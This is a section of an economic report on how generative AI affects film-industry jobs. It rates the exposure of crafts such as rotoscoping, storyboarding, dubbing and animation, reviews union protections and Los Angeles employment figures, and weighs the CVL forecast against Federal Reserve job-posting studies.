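Effects are probably the most automated stage of film-making, but effects workers don't all face the same risk. Software can trace an actor against a plain wall in minutes, but a person still has to measure the set and judge whether a digital river looks real. This section therefore defines a craft's exposure as the share of its tasks that AI can do or greatly speed up, which can be very different from the share of its workers who lose their jobs.

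### Exposure and job loss

Suppose 100 rotoscoping artists trace 1,000 shots a month, and AI cuts the labour on each shot by 60%, after allowing for time spent checking. Their employers now need only 40 artists for the same shots. But tracing has also become cheaper, so directors may order more of it. If orders double, there is work for 80 artists. For all 100 to keep their jobs, orders have to grow by a factor of

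1 ÷ (1 − *s*),

where *s* is the share of labour saved. At 60% that is 2.5, which might happen. At 90% it is 10, which is much less likely, because a two-hour film has only 172,800 frames and many of them need no tracing.

A single task that is hard to automate can also protect a whole job. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?* (2026) makes this point about work in general, and adds that far more firms in its region are retraining workers in exposed jobs than cutting back on hiring. *The Limits of Disruption* describes one such task in effects. Companies need software that gives the same result every time from the same settings, because many people work on a shot in turn and the director keeps asking for changes. If the director of the funeral-home comedy wants the hearse to move a little more slowly, the rain, the gate and the mourners should stay the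 same. A generative model may change all of them, and an artist then has to find and fix the differences.

Contracts can also protect jobs, as the writers' agreement does by making generated scripts financially unattractive. But people can lose work even when AI can't do any of their tasks. For example, AI can't carry a camera up a hill, but a director who generates the view from the top doesn't need a camera operator that day.

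### Craft by craft

The ratings below are judgments about tasks, not counts of jobs. Official job figures combine these crafts, so the evidence of lost work comes mostly from individual cases.

| Craft | What AI can now do | Main protection | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotoscoping and clean-up artists | Trace outlines, remove objects, fill gaps | Usually none | High |
| Concept and storyboard artists | Make detailed pictures from a description | Union contract on many studio films | High |
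| Dubbing actors and translators | Translate, speak the lines, match the lips | Varies by country | High |
| Script readers | Write loglines and summaries, and weaker notes | Union contract for studio staff, none for freelancers | High |
| Animators | Draw in-between frames, clean up drawings, make some finished movement | Animation Guild contract at many Los Angeles studios | Medium |
| Assistant editors | Transcribe, label and roughly assemble footage | Union contract on studio films | Medium |
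| Background actors | Fill distant crowds | Actors' contract, strongest for replicas | Medium |
| Stunt performers | Generate dangerous surroundings | Actors' contract | Low |
| Location crews | Replace some shoots, but little of the manual work | Union contract on studio films | Low |
| Writers, directors, editors and leads | Offer drafts, alternatives and small repairs | Strong contracts and bargaining power | Low |

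Rotoscoping artists are the most exposed because an outline is usually right or wrong, so a company can easily check the software's work. Many of them work for outside firms, often abroad, and a foreign firm could halve its staff without changing any American statistic. Ben Affleck has been less gloomy in public about effects work since it became known that he founded InterPositive. In November 2024 he said, "I wouldn't want to be in the VFX business," according to *For Hollywood, AI Is a Double-Edged Sword*. Jim Geduldick, who worked on *Here*, said in the same article that a film might no longer need 300 effects artists but would need a dedicated group to use the AI.

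Concept and storyboard artists face a different problem because their clients can now make the pictures themselves with AI. Nobody counts how often directors do this instead of calling an artist. Martin Scorsese's endorsement shows that even a director who can afford any artist may like making the pictures himself.

Animators' exposure is harder to judge because they do very different kinds of work. Software can draw the frames between two poses, clean up rough lines, or fit a digital skeleton to a character. But animators also make acting decisions, such as how a proud but tired woman would push a hearse, and a model's output may vary from one attempt to the next. People Matters' *Layoffs hit Hollywood* repeats a claim that AI has cut some animation costs by up to 90%, but the claim comes from some creators quoted by a cryptocurrency news site, so it is very weak evidence about a studio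 feature.

The best-documented losses among dubbing actors so far followed the German dispute over Netflix's training clause, and the parts went to other human actors. Translators may keep their jobs but earn less if distributors pay them to correct machine drafts at a lower rate than for translation. American writers feared much the same thing in 2023 and won contract protections against it.

Among script readers, freelancers are the most exposed, and the analyst who lost a third of her private clients is the clearest case of harm. Assistant editors have more varied work. Automatic transcripts remove only part of their job, which also includes preparing material for the effects and sound teams and tracking every version of the film.

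Background actors face a fairly direct threat from AI. In October 2025, while promoting his acting debut in *Marty Supreme*, the *Shark Tank* investor Kevin O'Leary argued that AI extras could save millions of dollars (Hannan, 2026, *AI & the Film Industry*). Saving that much would require a film with huge crowds. Hiring 100 extras for 40 days at an assumed $250 a day costs $1m, before costumes and meals. The actors' contract requires consent for a replica, but a crowd of invented faces doesn't replicate any real person.

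AI could either reduce or increase work for stunt performers. If a film uses a generated river, nobody has to jump into a real one. But software that puts a star's face on a double lets the double appear in close-up, which could create stunt work in shots that a director would once have filmed with the star.

AI can do few of the tasks of electricians, drivers and make-up artists, but they can still lose many days of work when shoots get shorter. Erwin shot three episodes of *Moses* in a week with a crew of 100. If a conventional shoot would have taken the same crew six weeks, which is only an assumption, each member missed five weeks' pay. Erwin says *Moses* would not have been made conventionally.

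Writers, directors, editors and leading actors are the safest group, partly because employers pay them for their judgment or fame and partly because they can refuse AI. In 2024 several studios went further than the writers' contract and banned AI from writers' rooms, and some writers had to sign certificates that the scripts were their own. Hannan reports that only acting demonstrably performed by people can now win an Oscar, which helps leading actors but not extras. Even so, writers have lost a lot of work. The Ankler's *Fade to Black* says that available writing jobs fell by 42% from 2023 to 2024, when AI was still too poor at scripts to be a likely cause.

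### What the crew unions won

The contract of IATSE, the main crew union, treats members' use of AI as union work, according to Hannan. An artist who makes a set extension with an image model therefore earns union pay and benefits, as she would if she painted it by hand. The 2024 agreement also bars employers from requiring anyone to write AI prompts in a way that displaces another covered employee.

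That second protection is weaker than it sounds, because studios hire crews film by film. If a studio hired eight concept artists for its last film and hires three for this one, it has displaced nobody on the current film. Hannan argues that when IATSE negotiates again in 2027, it should demand minimum staffing, as the writers got in 2023. This would protect crews, but a sensible minimum is harder to set for effects or art departments than for a writers' room, because one film may need 40 effects shots and the next 2,000.

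The Animation Guild, an IATSE branch with more than 5,000 members, asked for much more protection from AI than it got. In the guild's March 2024 survey of members, 61% were "extremely concerned" that AI would damage their job prospects, according to Animation Magazine. Kidscreen's *The Animation Guild sounds the alarm on AI's potential* adds that 87% wanted to stop studios from training models on members' work, and 67% wanted protection if they refused to use AI. The deal the guild reached that November let studios require members to use AI if the studios gave notice.

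Two members of the guild's negotiating committee urged a "no" vote. Mike Rianda, who directed *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, objected that the deal had no staffing minimums to protect crews from AI job losses. Members ratified it anyway. In TheWrap's *Animation Anger*, they also complained of low wages, burnout, outsourcing and having to do several people's jobs.

Most effects companies have no union contract. Their artists aren't entitled to notice, have no say over whether a company trains a model on their work, and have nobody to bargain over crew sizes. *The Limits of Disruption* describes a business with short-term jobs and unpaid overtime, in which artists often experience new technology as something that happens to them. IATSE has used the fear of AI to recruit effects workers, but a contract at one company doesn't stop a studio from sending the next film to a company in another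 country, where it may also collect a tax credit.

### Film jobs in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County lost 6,700 film and sound jobs, around 7% of the total, in the year to May 2026, according to state figures that People Matters reported under a headline about AI reshaping production. That figure is an unreliable measure of a trend. The California Employment Development Department's *Los Angeles-Long Beach-Glendale Metropolitan Division* (2026) lists 97,400 jobs for April 2026, only 2,200 fewer than a year earlier, so the annual loss tripled in one month. Between February and April alone, the county lost 6,500 jobs. Productions hire and release whole crews at once, and the state doesn't adjust these figures for the season.

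Statisticians also revise the figures heavily. In December 2025, the *All Employees* series on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, showed between 111,000 and 113,900 jobs for each month from May to September 2025. After the annual revision, the average for 2025 was 101,100. The revision was therefore probably larger than the 6,700 jobs that made the headlines.

The count covers people on company payrolls, including those at cinemas and recording studios. It excludes anyone on strike and the self-employed, so it doesn't capture freelance storyboard artists losing their clients.

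Yearly averages are steadier, and FRED has them for the county and for California as a whole:

| Year | Los Angeles County | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 126,800 | 144,000 |
| 2022 | 149,900 | 172,300 |
| 2023 | 109,800 | 131,900 |
| 2024 | 109,600 | 131,500 |
| 2025 | 101,100 | 123,300 |

Los Angeles County lost 48,800 jobs between 2022 and 2025, about a third of the total, and 82% of the loss came in 2023. The county accounted for nearly all of California's loss. A county report gives a slightly different count of 92,454 jobs in 2025, 36.3% below the 2022 peak but only 21.3% below 2019 (Hall 2026, in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis*). The drop from 2022 is larger because that year was the peak of a streaming boom.

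### Strikes, fewer series and work elsewhere

The 2023 strikes explain the timing of the biggest drop in jobs. Crews had nothing to film for months, and the official count left out the strikers. But the strikes ended that November, and the average for 2024 was no higher, so something else must have kept the jobs from returning.

One cause was that companies commissioned fewer films and series. American companies made 539 streaming series in 2022 and 414 in 2025, according to the county report. The number of scripted films and series shot in Los Angeles County fell from 228 in 2022 to 157 in 2024 (TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024*). Streaming companies had been spending heavily to win subscribers, and then investors started asking about profits.

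Production also went elsewhere. Los Angeles County's share of the country's streaming series fell from 34.6% in 2019 to 23.6% in 2025. The number made there still rose slightly, from about 90 before the boom to about 98, but it would have reached about 143 if the county had kept its 2019 share. The county report attributes more than three-quarters of the fall in cinema film production since 2019 to lost market share. A researcher on an earlier study told LAist that no single rival had taken the work, and Luminate (2026) found that many other production centres were struggling too.

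Mergers are a weaker explanation for losses up to May 2026. The largest, Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros Discovery, was still a proposal in August, when a county study put about 4,500 local film and television jobs at risk over three years. County officials stressed that this wasn't a forecast of layoffs. The 4,500 may also be job-years, each of which is one full-time job for one year, because in *4,500 LA Film, TV Jobs at Risk in Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger* (2026) they and two other groups of jobs add up to a total in job-years. If so, they amount to about 1,500 people out of work throughout the three years.

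AI can't have caused most of the fall since 2022. About 40,000 of the jobs disappeared in 2023, and OpenAI didn't show the first version of Sora until February 2024. AI could have contributed to the loss of another 8,500 jobs in 2025 and to the losses since. The Ankler's column blames AI for much of the collapse and calls it "subtraction by machine", but some of its evidence isn't about film-making. For example, it cites Amazon's plan to automate 75% of its operational workforce with robots.

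Even a fall in filming could have several causes. Crews in Los Angeles worked 4,711 shoot days on location in the second quarter of 2026, 12.7% fewer than a year earlier, according to *Film, Television Projects Falter but Tax Credits Bring in New Work* (2026). Some of the lost days may have moved to another state, some may reflect fewer series being commissioned, and a few may have been replaced by generated backdrops. A better test would compare payrolls at effects and post-production companies with those of caterers and drivers. If AI is the main cause, effects and post-production payrolls should shrink faster for the same number of productions.

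### The 2024 forecast and what followed

*Future Unscripted* (2024), by the consultancy CVL Economics, is the best-known forecast of AI's effect on these jobs. CVL surveyed 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries in late 2023. It predicted that AI would disrupt 118,500 American film, television and animation jobs by 2026, or 21.4% of the total. The Animation Guild was among the groups that commissioned the study, so its sponsors had an interest in a high estimate.

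A job counts as "disrupted" if AI consolidates, replaces or eliminates a significant number of its tasks (Los Angeles Times, 2024), so a disrupted job isn't necessarily lost. An assistant editor who no longer types transcripts might qualify. This broad definition makes the forecast nearly impossible to check, but a rough comparison is possible for California. CVL expected AI to affect 39,500 film jobs there, and the state's film and sound payrolls fell by 8,600 between 2023 and 2025 from all causes. Either most disrupted workers kept their jobs or the forecast was much too high. Neither figure includes freelancers, whom CVL thought especially vulnerable.

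The executives' ranking of crafts now looks only partly right. About a third expected sound editors and 3D modellers to lose work, but only 15% named storyboard artists, illustrators and animators. By 2026, storyboarding was one of the most common uses of AI in planning. 44% thought AI would soon produce convincing foreign dialogue, but the AI dub of *Banana Fish* may not have convinced viewers.

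CVL also worked on the county's 2026 report, which attributes most of the decline in film production to lost market share. Both findings can be right, because one is about what executives expected from AI and the other is about where companies filmed.

### Later studies

*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a Federal Reserve note published in March, compared job advertisements with the use of AI across 72 American industries between September 2023 and November 2025. Industries that adopted more AI did not advertise fewer jobs in the following months, although a fall would be expected if AI was replacing staff. Liu and Webber found the same when they compared about a million individual firms, using advertisements that required AI skills as a sign of adoption.

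Liu and Webber warn that they counted all of a firm's advertisements together. A studio could replace its advertisements for concept artists with the same number for data engineers, and its total would not change. The method also suits film poorly because productions find many of their crews through phone calls and union lists. The note is good evidence against a general collapse in hiring, but it provides almost no evidence about storyboard artists.

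Studies of individual occupations disagree. Dodini and Smith's *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* compared occupations within the same industry in Texas. By early 2025, advertisements for jobs in which AI could do 15% of the tasks had fallen by about 8% relative to those for jobs in which it could do 5%. National results were similar. Editors were among the most exposed workers, but the term probably refers to people who edit text, since the official list of occupations has a separate entry for film editors.

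The New York Fed used the same database of job advertisements and a similar measure of exposure. It found that advertisements for exposed jobs had begun to decline before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, which is hard to attribute to AI. The Texas comparison has the advantage that an industry-wide slump can't distort it. Together, the two studies make it plausible that AI has had a modest effect on some occupations, but neither looks at any film craft separately.

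Research on creative workers is somewhat more reassuring. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, summarises a study that found little evidence of a broad fall in artists' earnings, though an average across many kinds of artist could hide a fall in illustrators' earnings. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that advertisements for creative professionals rose over six months, but Adobe sells AI tools to those professionals, and the rise could be seasonal. The interviews in *The Limits of Disruption*, which date from 2025, also suggest that AI is moving effects work around rather than removing it.

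### First jobs and new jobs

Beginners may be more exposed than these averages suggest. CVL expected the losses to fall mostly on entry-level jobs, which would leave fewer people qualified for senior ones in 10 to 20 years. It also pointed out that people without money or family connections have relied on these jobs to get into the industry. According to Cartoon Brew, a 2025 Luminate study raised a similar concern about training animators.

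The general evidence on whether newcomers suffer most is mixed so far. The New York Fed found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations had moved roughly in parallel. Dodini and Smith think newcomers will suffer most, since most online advertisements are for people with little experience. In film, union contracts mainly protect people who already have union jobs, and when a company quietly decides not to replace a trainee, there is nobody to file a complaint.

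AI has also created some jobs. Studios were advertising nearly 30 AI-related posts in June 2026, and *Young Washington* employed five AI artists and an AI producer. Some of these jobs are very good, but many require research degrees or years of experience with particular software. A rotoscoping artist could learn to supervise a segmentation model fairly quickly, but an extra couldn't easily become a machine-learning engineer at Skywalker Sound.

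*As Hollywood jobs dry up, workers are quietly training AI models* (Priyadarshini, June 2026) described writers, editors and executives who were training AI for pay because they couldn't find enough film work. The pay was unstable and the work chaotic. AI training usually means ranking a model's answers, correcting them or writing better ones. A screenwriter who explains to a model why a scene doesn't work may be helping to make script notes cheaper, but refusing wouldn't protect her for long if the company can hire another screenwriter who needs the money.
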